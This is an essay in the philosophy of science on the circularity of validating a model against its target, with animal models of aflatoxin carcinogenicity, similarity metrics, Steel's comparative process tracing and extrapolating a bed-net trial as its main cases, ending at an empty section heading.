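# Circularity in validating a model against its target

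## Models, targets and the circular argument

Scientists often study one thing to learn about another. Toxicologists give a chemical to rats to find out whether it causes cancer in people. Economists try out auction rules in a laboratory before a government sells broadcasting licences under them. In each case they study a model of what they care about, and the work is worth doing only if the model is a good guide. But showing that it is a good guide seems to require the knowledge they were using the model to get. Philosophers of science have worked on this circularity for some decades, mainly as it arises in animal experiments and trials of social policy, and researchers who study AI systems now face it too.

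One example is aflatoxins, poisons that moulds produce on spoiled food. According to Trott, in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, scientists have known for decades that aflatoxins cause cancer in rats and that people who take them in get cancer more often than others do. But the correlation in people has another possible explanation. Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, points out that the exposed populations also had high rates of hepatitis B, a virus that is itself a leading cause of liver cancer. An experiment that gave aflatoxin to one group of people and kept it from another would separate the two causes, but no ethics committee would allow it. Tests on mice, unlike those on rats, did not find that aflatoxins cause cancer. A toxicologist therefore has to decide whether people are more like rats or mice in this respect.

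In this case the rat is the model and humans are the target. The target is the system or quantity that investigators want to learn about, and a model is whatever they study in its place, such as an animal, a computer simulation, a laboratory experiment or a test. A mechanism is the chain of causes by which an input produces an outcome. For aflatoxin, the chain runs from swallowing the poison, through its chemical changes in the body, to DNA damage and finally a tumour.

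Validation means showing that a model is a good enough guide to its target for a stated purpose. People who write simulations distinguish it from verification, which means showing that a program solves the equations it is meant to solve, whether or not those equations fit the target. A simulation of the liver could solve its equations to ten decimal places and still be useless to a toxicologist because the equations do not describe real livers accurately.

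Experimenters make a related distinction between internal and external validity, which Reiss (2018), in *Against external validity*, traces to a 1957 paper by Donald Campbell. An experiment has internal validity if the treatment caused the difference that the experimenter attributes to it. External validity is the degree to which a result found in one setting holds in another. A rat study with well-matched groups and exact doses may have high internal validity without showing whether the result holds in people. Russo (2009), in *Comparative process tracing*, objects that "external validity" covers two different inferences, one from a sample to the larger population it came from, and the other to a population that nobody sampled. Testing more rats can support the first inference, from two hundred rats to rats in general, but it doesn't help with the second, from rats to people.

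The same terms apply to AI research. An AI evaluation is a test, such as a set of programming problems, whose score is a guide to what an AI system can or will do outside the test. Most current AI systems contain a neural network, which is a web of adjustable numbers. An interpretability method is a procedure for finding out what that network represents or computes internally.

### The argument step by step

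The circular argument took shape in a dispute about animal research. LaFollette and Shanks (1995), in *Two Models of Models in Biomedical Research*, separated two uses of laboratory animals. The first is as a source of ideas. Elie Metchnikoff came to his theory of human immunity after watching digestion in the cells of a starfish larva, and it did not matter that those cells work quite differently from human immune cells. The problem arises with the second use, when researchers test a hypothesis about people on an animal. They reason by analogy that because the animal and people share properties *a* to *e*, and the animal also has property *f* (say, a tumour after a certain dose), people probably have *f* too. LaFollette and Shanks set three conditions on such an inference. The shared properties must be causal, and they must be causally connected with *f*. The third condition, on which most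 of the argument depends, is that there must be no causally relevant differences between the animal and people.

Daniel Steel, a philosopher of science, later gave the problem its name, the extrapolator's circle, in his book *Across the Boundaries* (2008). Put together from these writers, the argument has four premises:

1. Investigators need a model only when they cannot fully study the target.
2. The model is a good guide only if it shares with the target the features that matter to the result.
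3. To know which features matter, and that model and target share them, investigators need causal knowledge of the target.
4. Whoever has that causal knowledge does not need the model.

It seems to follow that investigators can show a model to be a good guide only where they have no use for one.

Hardly anyone would deny the second premise outright. What LaFollette and Shanks add is evidence that, for animals and people, one cannot take its fulfilment for granted. One might hope that two species which do the same job with the same organ also do it in the same way. Phenol, a common industrial chemical, is a counterexample. Cats, rats, pigs and people can all make it soluble enough to excrete, and they do so by attaching either sulphate or glucuronic acid to it. People handle 80% of it by the sulphate route and 12% by the other; rats split it 45% to 40%; pigs rely almost wholly on glucuronic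 acid and cats are poor at using it. Kinship is not a safe sign either. Tests for cancer in rats and mice, which are close relatives, gave the same verdict on only 70% of the chemicals, and on 51% when the tumours had to appear at the same site. (LaFollette and Shanks also believed that people are closer relatives of pigs than of rats. Genetic studies have since found the opposite, so the phenol case is no evidence against kinship, but the figures for rats and mice stand.)

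Partial agreement raises a further difficulty for the third premise. Suppose that the animal has mechanisms *a*, *b*, *c*, *d* and *e*, that people have *a*, *b*, *c*, *x* and *y*, and that the chemical acts on *a*, *b* and *c*. LaFollette and Shanks argue that we can safely expect the same response in both only if *a*, *b* and *c* work independently of the other mechanisms, and the parts of a living body rarely work independently. The toxicologist therefore has to know which mechanisms the two species share and also how, in both people and rats, those mechanisms depend on the ones that are not shared.

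A researcher could instead assume that the model and target match until somebody finds a difference, a policy Steel calls simple induction. Trott, following Steel, points out the odd consequence that the less people know about the model and target, the fewer differences they can name and the more freely they may extrapolate. The policy also gives different answers for aflatoxin depending on whether the model is the rat or the mouse. Reiss grants that it does no harm where an effect is large enough to swamp every difference between individuals. Parachutes, for example, don't need a new trial for each group of people, but few questions in toxicology involve effects that large.

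Steel treats the circle as a challenge that any method of extrapolation has to meet. In a passage from his book that Trott quotes, he says one must explain how investigators could know that model and target are relevantly alike "without already knowing the causal relationship in the target". Opponents of animal experiments have used the circle to argue for a stronger conclusion. *Limited Predictive Value of Research Using Animals*, a page by the animal-rights organisation PETA, draws on a 2018 review by Pandora Pound and Merel Ritskes-Hoitinga and cites the circle to support the view that animal results would not carry over to people even if laboratories did better experiments.

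### Impossible, or merely redundant

The argument has two possible conclusions, and it matters a good deal which of them somebody is defending.

One conclusion is that validation is impossible. LaFollette and Shanks come close to this when they write that researchers can't be confident that no relevant differences exist until they have done tests in humans, even though the point of using animals was to avoid such tests. A year later, their chapter *Causal Disanalogy I* in *Brute Science* (LaFollette and Shanks 1996) demanded extensive and controlled human tests. If those tests are unethical, nobody will ever know whether the rat was a good model for humans.

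The other conclusion is that validation is possible but makes the model redundant. LaFollette and Shanks also reach it, arguing that by the time researchers know enough about people to trust the animal model, they probably know most of what they hoped to learn from it. Khosrowi gives the clearest example. Suppose that in the model, X causes Y through an intermediate step Z (X→Z→Y). An investigator wants to know whether X also causes Y in the target, and she checks whether the target has the same mechanism to be sure that the model is suitable. If she finds that X produces Z and Z produces Y in the target, she has answered her question from the target alone, and the experiment on the model contributed nothing.

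The impossibility claim starts from what investigators cannot find out about the target, and the redundancy claim from what they have found out, so the two need different replies. A reply to the impossibility claim must produce obtainable evidence that the model is suitable. A reply to the redundancy claim must show that this evidence does not by itself answer the original question. A method that breaks the circle must do both. Khosrowi, citing Steel, states the requirement this way: extrapolation must work from partial information about the target that is not enough to reveal the effect on its own. A method can easily meet one half of this requirement and miss the other. A full human trial would show whether rats are good guides to aflatoxin's effects in people, but it would also make the rat studies unnecessary. The fact that rats and people are both mammals is easy to establish, but it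 does not validate the rat as a model.

Both conclusions are also weaker as LaFollette and Shanks state them than in the bare argument. They say that researchers would "likely" know "most" of what the animal could reveal, and the remainder may be what a regulator wants, such as the effect of a dose to which no human population has yet been exposed. In the 1996 chapter, they deny that differences between species make animal research worthless. They call its predictive value uncertain at best, which falls well short of saying that prediction is impossible.

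### Why similarity does not settle the matter

A natural reply to the circularity is that investigators don't have to trace causes. On this view, they can list the features of the model and of the target, count how many the two share, and trust the model if the count is high enough.

The philosopher Michael Weisberg has worked out the most exact version of this idea, though for a somewhat different end. Weisberg (2012), in *Getting Serious About Similarity*, wanted to explain what it means for an idealised model to resemble a real system. He started from a theory of everyday similarity judgements by the psychologist Amos Tversky. Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, treated objects as collections of features and made their similarity depend on the features they have in common and the features that only one of them has. Weisberg applied this to models. Write M for the set of the model's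 features, T for the target's, and *f* for a function that gives each set of features a weight. In simplified form the similarity of model *m* to target *t* is then

S(m, t) = f(M ∩ T) / [ f(M ∩ T) + f(M − T) + f(T − M) ]

The numerator is the weight of the features that the model and the target share. The denominator is that weight plus the weight of the features that only one of them has. The score runs from 0, for nothing in common, to 1, for a perfect match. Weisberg also divides the features into attributes, such as how segregated a city is, and mechanisms, such as the rule by which households decide to move, so that a modeller can give more weight to one group than the other.

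Suppose a target has three features: a certain diet, lifespan and way of breaking down a poison. Model A shares the diet and the lifespan. Model B shares only the way of breaking down the poison. Neither model has any feature that the target lacks.

| | All weights equal | Diet 1, lifespan 1, breakdown of the poison 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2/3 | 2/6 = 1/3 |
| Model B | 1/3 | 4/6 = 2/3 |

A is the better model with equal weights, but B is better with the other weights. The facts about the animals are the same in both columns, so the ranking depends on the weights, and one has to ask where they come from.

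Weisberg answers that scientists set the weights according to their goals, and that context and earlier practice determine which features go on the list. This is partly right, since a toxicologist studying tumours has no reason to care about fur colour. But her goal does not determine how much lifespan matters to tumours compared with the breakdown of the poison. That depends on how aflatoxin causes cancer, and the comparison is useful only if the weights reflect how it does so in people. She gives the breakdown of the poison a weight of 4 because she already believes something about the mechanism in the target. The weights therefore rely on the third premise, which the appeal to similarity was supposed to make unnecessary.

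Equal weights don't make the score neutral, because it still depends on how finely each feature is described. If she described the breakdown of the poison as four separate chemical steps and B shared them all, the list would have six features and B would score 4/6 with every weight equal to 1. Splitting the feature into four has the same effect as giving it a weight of 4. In psychology, *Respects for Similarity* cites a 1985 argument by Murphy and Medin that, since the weights shift with context and task, the real explanation lies in whatever selects the attributes, and similarity is the result.

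Even with a fixed list of features and agreed weights, it is still unclear what counts as sharing a feature. Khosrowi (2018), in *Getting Serious about Shared Features*, considers several readings. If shared features must be identical, nearly every useful model fails, because its numbers never match the target's exactly. If they need only be close, someone has to decide how close is enough. For a liver enzyme that works at 90% of the human rate, the answer depends on whether the 10% difference affects tumours in people, which is again a question about the target. Khosrowi reports that another critic, Tal, had already suspected a circularity in Weisberg's account.

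A similarity score therefore cannot replace validation, but it is a good way to record causal judgements that somebody has already made. None of this refutes Weisberg's account of what scientists mean when they call a model similar to its target, or of why they may disagree about it.

### How much knowledge of the target is enough

If similarity cannot replace causal knowledge, the defender of models has to reconsider how much causal knowledge the argument requires. The argument is weakest in its use of the phrase "causal knowledge of the target". In the third premise the phrase means whatever knowledge is needed to judge the model, but in the fourth it has to mean knowledge that already contains the answer. The argument works only if these are the same, and in many cases they do not appear to be.

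In Khosrowi's chain, an investigator who knows that X produces Z and that Z produces Y in the target does not need the model. If she knows only that Z appears in people after exposure to X, she cannot conclude that X causes Y in people, because Z might be harmless there. But if Z had not appeared, she would have had good reason to doubt that the rat was a good model. Partial knowledge like this can count for or against a model without making it superfluous. Steel's own method, comparative process tracing, relies on such knowledge by comparing the mechanisms in the model and the target only at the stages where they are likely to differ.

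How much partial knowledge is enough depends on how ambitious the conclusion is. Khosrowi distinguishes three levels at which two populations may differ. The first is how common an influential factor is. For example, smaller classes may help pupils more where teachers are good, and one district may have better teachers than another. The second is how strongly that factor acts, or even in which direction. The third is the structure of the mechanism, since a path from cause to outcome may exist in one population and not in the other. A researcher who wants to know only whether aflatoxin can cause cancer in people at all can mostly consider structure, but predicting the number of cases per thousand requires getting all three levels right, so the circularity is much harder to avoid.

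Apart from what they know about the mechanism in question, investigators may know how well the model matched the target in other cases. LaFollette and Shanks discuss this reply under the heading "it just works". They take their example from the philosopher Ronald Giere, who observed that all of the roughly thirty agents then known to cause cancer in humans also cause it in laboratory rats at high doses. The argument is that this record gives us a reason to trust results from rats when we test the next chemical.

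LaFollette and Shanks have two answers, and the better known is statistical. Giere's figure is for sensitivity, the share of human carcinogens that the rat test catches. A useful test also needs specificity, the share of harmless substances that it clears. In one set of 20 chemicals that probably do not cause cancer in people, 19 caused it in rats, a specificity of 0.05. If both figures held in general, a positive result would be only about 1.05 times (1/0.95) as likely for a carcinogen as for a harmless chemical. If one chemical in ten were a carcinogen, a positive result would raise the probability of a chemical being one from 10% to about 10.5%. Twenty chemicals are too few to generalize from. LaFollette and Shanks also give a milder estimate, but it relies on the assumption that rats agree with people as often as they agree with mice. On that assumption, rodent tests misclassify 30% of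 chemicals, 27% as false alarms and 3% as missed dangers.

Their other answer is that the thirty chemicals may not be typical. If twenty-four of them belonged to one chemical family, the record would support trust in rats for that family and little else. This objection is serious, but it is different from the circularity objection. A track record uses knowledge of the target in *old* cases to judge the model on a *new* one, so it is neither unobtainable nor redundant. It doesn't establish whether the new case is similar enough to the old ones.

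Regulators use knowledge of this kind. Reiss quotes a principle of the International Agency for Research on Cancer, part of the World Health Organization, that every known human carcinogen adequately tested in animals has caused cancer in at least one animal species. A positive animal result is therefore expected if a substance is dangerous to people, which makes it evidence of that danger even if nobody has shown that the animal is a good model. The converse does not follow, since many substances may cause cancer in some animal but not in people. The agency's rules, as Reiss quotes them, reflect this. Strong animal evidence could move a substance with limited human evidence from "possibly" to "probably" carcinogenic to humans. If the human evidence was inadequate, the higher category required both sufficient animal evidence and strong evidence that the mechanism also operates in people.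 Reiss found such upgrades to be very rare.

The investigators' purpose in using the model also matters. The philosopher Wendy Parker has argued that one should ask whether a model is adequate for a particular purpose, rather than whether it represents its target well in general. A test that raises too many false alarms but misses almost nothing may be adequate for deciding which chemicals to study further, yet useless for estimating how many people a chemical will harm. LaFollette and Shanks themselves accept that rats are good enough guides to what concentrated sulphuric acid does to human tissue, since that depends on simple chemistry, but they deny that rats are good enough guides to the effects of years of exposure to traces of the same acid.

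Reiss describes a case in which an animal model served a modest but useful purpose. Experimenters exposed mice and rats to vinyl chloride, a chemical used in making plastics, and found angiosarcomas of the liver, an extremely rare kind of tumour. Doctors then found the same tumour in people who had been exposed to the chemical. The tumour is so rare that other causes could hardly explain its appearance among them. Researchers learned from the animals what to look for, but the proof that vinyl chloride causes the tumour in people came from the human cases, so nobody had to validate the rodents for predicting human cancer in general.

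Using a model for a limited purpose still requires evidence about the target. Someone who uses rats to choose chemicals for further study needs reason to think that rat tests seldom miss a human carcinogen. But they can have that evidence without knowing the mechanism of each human cancer or whether the next chemical causes cancer in people.

Reiss would go further and drop the whole framing. He disputes what amounts to the first premise, pointing out that scientists can nearly always study the target in some way, even though they usually cannot experiment on it. Let *p* be the probability that the best direct study gives to a hypothesis about the target, *q* the probability that a study of the model gives to the matching hypothesis about the model, and *r* the reliability of the inference from the model to the target. On Reiss's reckoning, studying the model is worthwhile only if *rq* is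 greater than *p*. If direct study gives 0.7 and *r* is 0.85, the study of the model has to reach about 0.82. This slightly understates the value of models, because *rq* leaves out the chance that a hypothesis is true of people even when it is false of rats. It also ignores the possibility of combining the two studies. Still, using a model adds a second source of error, so there should be a reason for doing it.

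Reiss proposes starting with the hypothesis about the target and asking what evidence would support it, with animal studies as one kind among several. This is sensible advice, and it makes the question of whether rats are a good model in general less pressing. It is less clear that it removes the circularity. In Reiss's account, the agency's principle plays the role that a validated model plays in others, and it too rests on data about people. Reiss concedes that animal evidence would need stronger principles of this type to do much to justify a conclusion about humans. Researchers would have to establish those principles with limited access to the target.

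### Induction and underdetermination

The circle is distinct from more general doubts about scientific knowledge and can't be dismissed along with them. The doubt usually raised is Hume's problem of induction, the problem of what justifies the belief that the future will resemble the past. Reiss notes that one can describe it in the same terms, with bread up to today as the model and bread tomorrow as the target. But either problem can remain when the other is removed. Even if a toxicologist knew that nature was perfectly uniform, so that the same causes always had the same effects, she still wouldn't know whether the same causes were at work in people as in rats, and the results from mice would still contradict those from rats. If she could experiment freely on people instead, she would no longer need rats and the circle would disappear, but Hume's question about tomorrow would remain. Similar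 circles do arise for new instruments, in what the sociologist Harry Collins calls the experimenters' regress, and for the first measure of a quantity, when there is nothing independent to check it against.

Underdetermination means that several hypotheses fit the same data equally well. Unlike the circle, which concerns limits on access to the target, it can arise even when an investigator has full access to the system she is studying. Russo raises this problem against Steel, arguing that different mechanisms can produce the same pattern of probabilities, so correctly inferring that aflatoxin causes cancer in people does not show how it does so.

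A model can match its target's output while working by a different mechanism. Birds move air through their lungs in one direction using air sacs, while mammals pump it in and out with a diaphragm. Both oxygenate their blood, so a physiologist who could measure only blood oxygen would find that the two matched every time. She would have no reason to expect the match to last if a drug acted on the diaphragm.

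## Comparing the model's mechanism with part of the target's

A physiologist who can measure only blood oxygen sees the result of breathing but none of the steps that lead to it. In Daniel Steel's method, comparative process tracing, investigators examine one or two steps in the target's mechanism and infer what they need to know about the rest. *Models and mechanisms*, a paper that proposes the method for animal research, requires any account of extrapolation to avoid circularity and to explain how researchers can extrapolate when model and target differ in ways that matter. Doing both is hard because researchers need information about the target to find the differences.

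### The steps of the method

Investigators start with the model, where they are free to experiment. They work out its mechanism link by link, asking what traces each supposed link would leave and then looking for them. The best traces appear if the link is at work and only then. Suppose that experiments on an animal yield the chain that Khosrowi uses to explain the method:

C → X → A → Z → B → E → Y

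C is exposure to a poison, Y is a tumour, and the letters between them are stages in what the body does with the poison.

The investigators then ask where the target is likely to differ from the model in a way that matters, which for Steel means a way that affects whether the causal claim is true of the target. People have bigger livers than rats, which need not affect whether a poison causes cancer in people, but a difference in how the liver breaks down the poison often does. Suppose the stages where a difference that matters is likely are Z and E.

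Steel argues that the investigators need to examine only E in people, rather than both stages, provided that E is a bottleneck, meaning a stage through which every influence of C on Y must pass. They check whether E changes in people when C changes.

If E does not change, the chain has broken somewhere between C and E. The investigators don't need to know whether it broke at X, A, Z or B, because the poison has no other route to a tumour. If E does change, C has affected it through X, A, Z and B, or through whatever people have in their place. People may use a different enzyme at Z, for example, but if the poison still affects E, the difference does not matter to whether C causes Y. The same is true of differences that nobody suspected. A match at X would give much less assurance, since the chain could still break at any later stage.

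Nobody has checked the step from E to Y in people. If the investigators had, they would know that C produces E and E produces Y in people, and they would not need the animal. The method avoids this circularity by inferring the step from the animal, assuming that it works the same way in people. But the method would miss a difference that arises after E, or a route from C to Y that bypasses E and exists only in people.

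### The extrapolation theorem

Steel states this reasoning formally as the extrapolation theorem, and Russo sets out its conditions. The theorem concerns whether C is a positive causal factor for Y, which Steel defines in two ways. In the comparative sense, Y is greater at every value of C within some range than at a chosen baseline. In the monotonic sense, Y rises with C throughout the range. If tumours are more common at every dose from 1 to 10 than at zero, but less common at 10 than at 5, the poison is a positive causal factor only in the comparative sense.

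A disrupting factor blocks every mechanism from C to Y in the individuals who have it. A mechanism is positively consonant if its paths do not have opposing effects on Y. The mechanism of a chemical that damaged DNA but also killed cells about to turn cancerous would fail this condition, so finding one of its paths intact in people would not show whether the chemical did more harm than good.

Suppose that C is a positive causal factor for Y in the model and that the mechanism connecting them is positively consonant. Then, by the theorem, C is a positive causal factor for Y in the target if and only if at least some members of the target population have an undisrupted mechanism from C to Y.

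"At least some" is a weak requirement, which limits what the theorem can establish. Suppose a poison adds 20 percentage points to the cancer risk of anyone whose mechanism is undisrupted and does nothing to anyone else. Exposing everyone raises the cancer rate by 0.2 points if 1% of people have an undisrupted mechanism, and by 18 points if 90% do. In both cases, the theorem implies only that the poison is a positive causal factor. Khosrowi (2021), in *What's (Successful) Extrapolation?*, separates three questions about a target: whether an intervention will have some effect there, whether it will have the same effect as in the model, and how large the effect will be after allowing for differences between the model and the target. Comparative process tracing answers only the first.

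### Aflatoxin in rats, mice and people

Steel's main example is aflatoxin. It caused cancer in rats but not in mice, and its effect on people is hard to separate from that of hepatitis B. His account of the biology, which Trott quotes at length, relies on a 1999 paper by Hengstler and colleagues.

The liver processes many foreign chemicals in two phases. Enzymes of the first phase alter the molecule, which turns aflatoxin into a form that can attack DNA. Enzymes of the second phase make the product less harmful and easier to excrete, often by attaching another molecule to it. According to Steel, the first phase works in much the same way in rats, mice and people, but runs faster in mice. The second phase is extremely effective at detoxifying aflatoxin in mice, but not in rats or people. A toxicologist who compared only the first phase might therefore have wrongly expected mice to be in the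 most danger.

In rat livers, the product that escapes detoxification binds to guanine, one of the four bases in DNA, forming a complex called an adduct. Cells with these adducts had unusually many mutations in which an adenine–thymine pair replaced a guanine–cytosine pair. Researchers found the same kind of mutation in living rats and in laboratory cultures of several kinds of cell, including human cells. They also found it in activated oncogenes, genes that can drive a cell towards cancer, in rats given aflatoxin but not in untreated controls.

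| | Rats | Mice | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| First phase | Similar | Similar but faster | Similar |
| Second phase | Weak protection | Strong protection | Weak protection |
| Aflatoxin–DNA adducts | Closer to the human level, but below it | Further from the human level | Highest, measured in cultured cells |
| Cancer | Yes, in experiments | Not found | More common in exposed groups, where hepatitis B is also common |

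In the chain, the second phase can be read as Z, a stage where species are likely to differ, and DNA damage as E. Researchers could examine this damage in human cells in a dish without poisoning anyone. In this comparison, humans resembled rats more than mice, so Steel concludes that the rat was the better model.

An aflatoxin adduct is also useful evidence because it contains part of the poison, so hepatitis B cannot produce one even though it can cause liver tumours. Finding adducts shows that the poison reached the DNA, but not that the poison rather than the virus caused any particular tumour.

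Trott points out that the rat cells were in living animals and the human cells were in culture, so some of the difference in the number of adducts may come from the culture. A better comparison would also include rat cells in culture. This weakness matters most when using the case to estimate a quantity. Since human cells had more adducts than rat cells, Trott suggests that the effect in rats may be a lower bound on the effect in people. That follows only if an adduct is at least as likely to lead to a tumour in people as in rats. If people repaired damaged DNA better, they could have more adducts and fewer tumours. The theorem does not help here, because it does not cover the strength of the step from E to Y.

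### Whether the rats were redundant

Khosrowi reports that Reiss (2010), in a review of *Across the Boundaries*, doubted that the aflatoxin research had escaped the circle. The human data offer some grounds for this doubt. According to a 1993 assessment by the International Agency for Research on Cancer, which Khosrowi cites, exposed people had a significantly higher risk of liver cancer even after researchers took hepatitis B infection into account. If that is right, a toxicologist could have made a fair case against aflatoxin from human data alone, and a stronger one by adding the evidence of adducts in human cells. It is then unclear what the rat experiments contributed.

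In a later paper, Khosrowi says he thinks "circle" is often the wrong word, because investigators rarely need to know the whole answer before they can use the model. More often, evidence about the target gradually makes the evidence from the model less important, which he calls the extrapolator's bind. He measures the model's importance by how the conclusion would change if the model's result had been different, and by how much confidence the result adds to a conclusion that stays the same. On his account, an extrapolation succeeds if it answers the question asked with enough justification and accuracy, and if the model's result still matters enough to the answer. He leaves open how much is enough in each case.

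If rats had developed adducts but no tumours, the adducts in human cells would have been much less alarming, and toxicologists would have had more reason to suspect that exposed people differed from others in some other, unmeasured way. The actual results from rats therefore added confidence. The mice added some too, since their strong second phase gives a reason why the same poison did not give them tumours. On Khosrowi's measure the animals were not redundant, though they mattered less than they would have without the human data.

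His account also reveals an awkward feature of Steel's method. The more general a conclusion is, the less evidence it requires. Comparative process tracing is meant only to support very general conclusions, such as "Aflatoxin can cause cancer in people." Investigators therefore need to know less about the target, but what they do know is also more likely to be enough to establish the conclusion without the model.

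Reiss's broader complaint is that the method requires too much knowledge. Mechanisms in biology are often so complicated that researchers have trouble learning them even in the model, and they frequently accept a causal claim long before they understand how the cause works. In the social sciences, he calls the attempt "quite hopeless". This fairly describes how seldom investigators can use the method, but it does not show that the method fails when they can. They seem able to use it for aflatoxin.

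He also suggests describing evidence like the adducts differently. In his theory, DNA damage and gene mutations directly support the hypothesis that a substance causes cancer in people, and nobody has to validate the rat first. But DNA damage supports that hypothesis only if there is reason to think that such damage leads to tumours. The rat experiments provide part of that reason, so they still have part of the role that Steel gives them.

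### Choosing the stages to compare

The method requires investigators to know where model and target are likely to differ, and this seems to be knowledge about the target that they lack. Steel answers in part that they can get it from other models. Rats and mice respond differently to aflatoxin, and researchers can trace this difference to the second phase by experimenting on both. Because these two related species differ at that stage, researchers have a reason to check it in people. Khosrowi lists three kinds of evidence behind the aflatoxin comparison, none of which requires experiments on people: evidence about the mechanism in animals, evidence that the effect varies between species, and evidence about which differences in mechanism produce this variation.

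Comparing rats and mice is not conclusive, since they might agree at a stage where people differ from both. Choosing a late stage, E, limits the harm from overlooking a difference, because any upstream difference that matters will still affect E. An error is serious only if it concerns what happens after E or whether E is really a bottleneck in people.

A match at E may also fail to show a shared mechanism, since different mechanisms can leave the same trace. In later work, Steel addresses this problem with distinctive markers, also called fingerprints, which are traces that one mechanism leaves and its rivals do not. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 50% chance that people share the rat's mechanism, and a marker appears 90% of the time if they do. If the marker appears 10% of the time when they don't, finding it raises the probability of a shared mechanism to 90%. If it appears 60%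 of the time when they don't, the probability rises only to 60%.

Steel combines this idea with a kind of diagram called a chain graph. In the more familiar causal diagrams, arrows run from causes to effects. A chain graph may also contain plain lines, which can join two things that go together although neither causes the other. One can use a line for the likeness between a rat's mechanism and a person's:

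tumours in rats ← rat mechanism — human mechanism → tumours in people

The Markov condition, a rule for reading such diagrams, implies that if we already know everything about a point that separates two others, we can learn nothing new about one of them from the other. Here the human mechanism separates the rats' tumours from the people's. An investigator who fully knew the human mechanism would learn nothing more about people from the rats, which is the redundancy half of the circle. But if she had seen only a marker that the human mechanism produces, it would be more likely that people share the rat's mechanism, yet she would not know everything about theirs, so she could still learn about people from the rats.

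The diagram shows what kind of evidence about the target the method needs, but it does not supply that evidence. To call a marker distinctive, an investigator must know what the rival mechanisms are and that they would not produce it. The chemistry makes this easy to establish for aflatoxin adducts, but it would be much harder for a pattern in employment figures or test scores.

### Extrapolation without tracing the process

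Francesco Guala, a philosopher of economics, argues in *Extrapolation, Analogy, and Comparative Process Tracing* (2010) that Steel's proposal is the best analysis of extrapolation so far, but that it is similar in spirit to reasoning by analogy and superior mainly in detail. According to Russo, Steel accepts that his method is a form of analogical reasoning. The detail is still important, since Steel's criticism of Guala's earlier work was that it told investigators to look for relevant similarities without saying enough about where to look.

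Guala also suggests that some extrapolations may not need process tracing. One candidate comes from his work on the auctions of broadcasting licences that the US Federal Communications Commission held in 1994. The possible rules were too complicated for theorists to predict what bidders would do, so experimenters tested them in a laboratory, and the commission adopted the ones that worked best. As Reiss describes this strategy, people build the target to resemble the model instead of finding out whether it already does. Toxicologists can't use it to extrapolate from rats to humans, because they can't redesign the human liver. Reiss adds that the strategy works only for new institutions, and only as far as they can copy the conditions of the laboratory.

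*Extrapolating from model organisms in pharmacology* compares Steel's method with counting past successes, reasoning from evolutionary kinship, and checking whether a result holds across several models. It uses examples from the development of statins, which lower cholesterol, to argue that an extrapolation is more reliable the more directly it establishes that the model and humans share a mechanism. This favours Steel's method where investigators can apply it.

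### Predicting what nobody has tried

One advantage in the aflatoxin case was that people had already eaten contaminated food and some had already developed liver cancer. The question was whether aflatoxin had contributed to those cancers, instead of or in addition to the virus. Khosrowi calls this attributive extrapolation, in which the suspected cause and effect have both occurred in the target and the investigator wants to know whether to attribute the effect to the cause.

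Governments and charities that have a trial showing a programme worked in one place usually want to know what it would do in a place that has never had it. Khosrowi calls this predictive extrapolation. He argues that Steel's method can't use the evidence economists prefer here, which is statistical data collected without intervening, because neither the cause nor the effect has yet occurred in the target.

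He gives the example of free bed nets treated with insecticide. A trial in population A finds that handing out nets (X) leads people to hang them properly over their beds (Z), and that properly hung nets reduce malaria (Y). But in some places people use the nets for fishing. An official wants to know whether the mechanism X → Z → Y would operate in population B, where nobody has ever handed out nets.

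No one in B has a net yet, so X and Z are zero for everyone there. If some people did have nets, she could check whether properly hung nets were more common among those who had received nets than in the whole population, and whether malaria was less common among those with properly hung nets. She cannot make either comparison in B, because the people with X = 0 are the whole population, and so are the people with Z = 0.

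More data would not help. Two villages could each have a malaria rate of 30% and no nets, but differ in what they would do if they received some: one would hang nearly all of them over beds, and the other would take nearly all of them to the lake. Before the nets arrive, the figures for X, Z and Y are identical in the two villages, however many people the official surveys. She could hand out some nets and observe the result, but then she would be measuring the effect in B directly and would no longer need the trial in A. Data on an earlier programme in B might be informative, but only if she had reason to think that people would respond to nets in the same way, and that assumption may be as hard to support as her original one.

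Interventions can also change the mechanism investigators have studied. Trott quotes an example that Steel takes from the anthropologist James Scott. An irrigation project in a Malaysian village allowed farmers to grow two rice crops a year instead of one. At first both labourers and landowners did better. But growing two crops required a quick harvest, and landowners came to prefer renting combine harvesters to hiring labourers. Wages declined, as did the feasts, bonuses and lenient tenancies that landowners had used to secure future workers. Someone who had correctly described the village economy before the project could still have been wrong about the project's effects, because it changed the relations she had described.

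### Asking people what they would do

For predictive cases, Khosrowi proposes that economists use more qualitative evidence, such as interviews, observation of daily life and the judgement of people with local knowledge. He also points out that researchers can sometimes test one part of a mechanism separately. They could catch mosquitoes in B and see whether the insecticide kills them, without handing out any nets. This resembles the tests of aflatoxin on human cells.

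To learn about the step from receiving nets to hanging them, researchers could ask the villagers. People who need fishing nets may be able to say that they would use free bed nets for fishing, and others may know how local customs would affect their neighbours' choices. Such answers could reveal an important difference between A and B, but an official could not learn from any number of interviews how far malaria would fall. Qualitative evidence therefore avoids the circle in the way that Steel requires, because it provides only partial information about the target and the trial in A can still add to it. It could also help to justify the assumptions behind statistical methods that adjust a trial's result for differences between populations.

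Khosrowi acknowledges that people may overestimate how faithfully they will follow instructions, or misreport their plans because they want the programme to go ahead. They also could not be expected to foresee some effects, such as how treating children for worms affects their results at school. He recommends precautions such as using several sources, asking people about others' behaviour instead of their own, and removing incentives to answer falsely. He also says that there is still no general method for combining qualitative and quantitative evidence.

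The proposal seems better at detecting differences than at confirming similarity. If most villagers say they would fish with the nets, even though saying so could stop them from getting any, the official has good reason not to rely on the trial. If they say they would hang the nets over their beds, she learns less, because people who wanted free nets for any purpose would say the same. To decide how far to trust them, she would want to know how often people kept such promises in other places where charities had handed out nets, and would then have to judge whether the villagers of B are as truthful as those people. That is another extrapolation, but she can investigate the honesty of survey answers without first knowing what the nets would do in B.

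## Correcting a model's answer with limited data from the target

Suppose the official learns that the villagers of B are truthful and would hang the nets over their beds. She can expect malaria to fall, but she doesn't know by how much. The figure from the trial in A will be wrong for B if the two populations differ in anything that affects how well nets work, such as the number of young children. Statisticians can correct such a figure with data much cheaper than a full trial in the target. They can adjust for known differences between the populations, or they can measure the model's errors on a small sample of the target and subtract them.

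### Reweighting by subgroup

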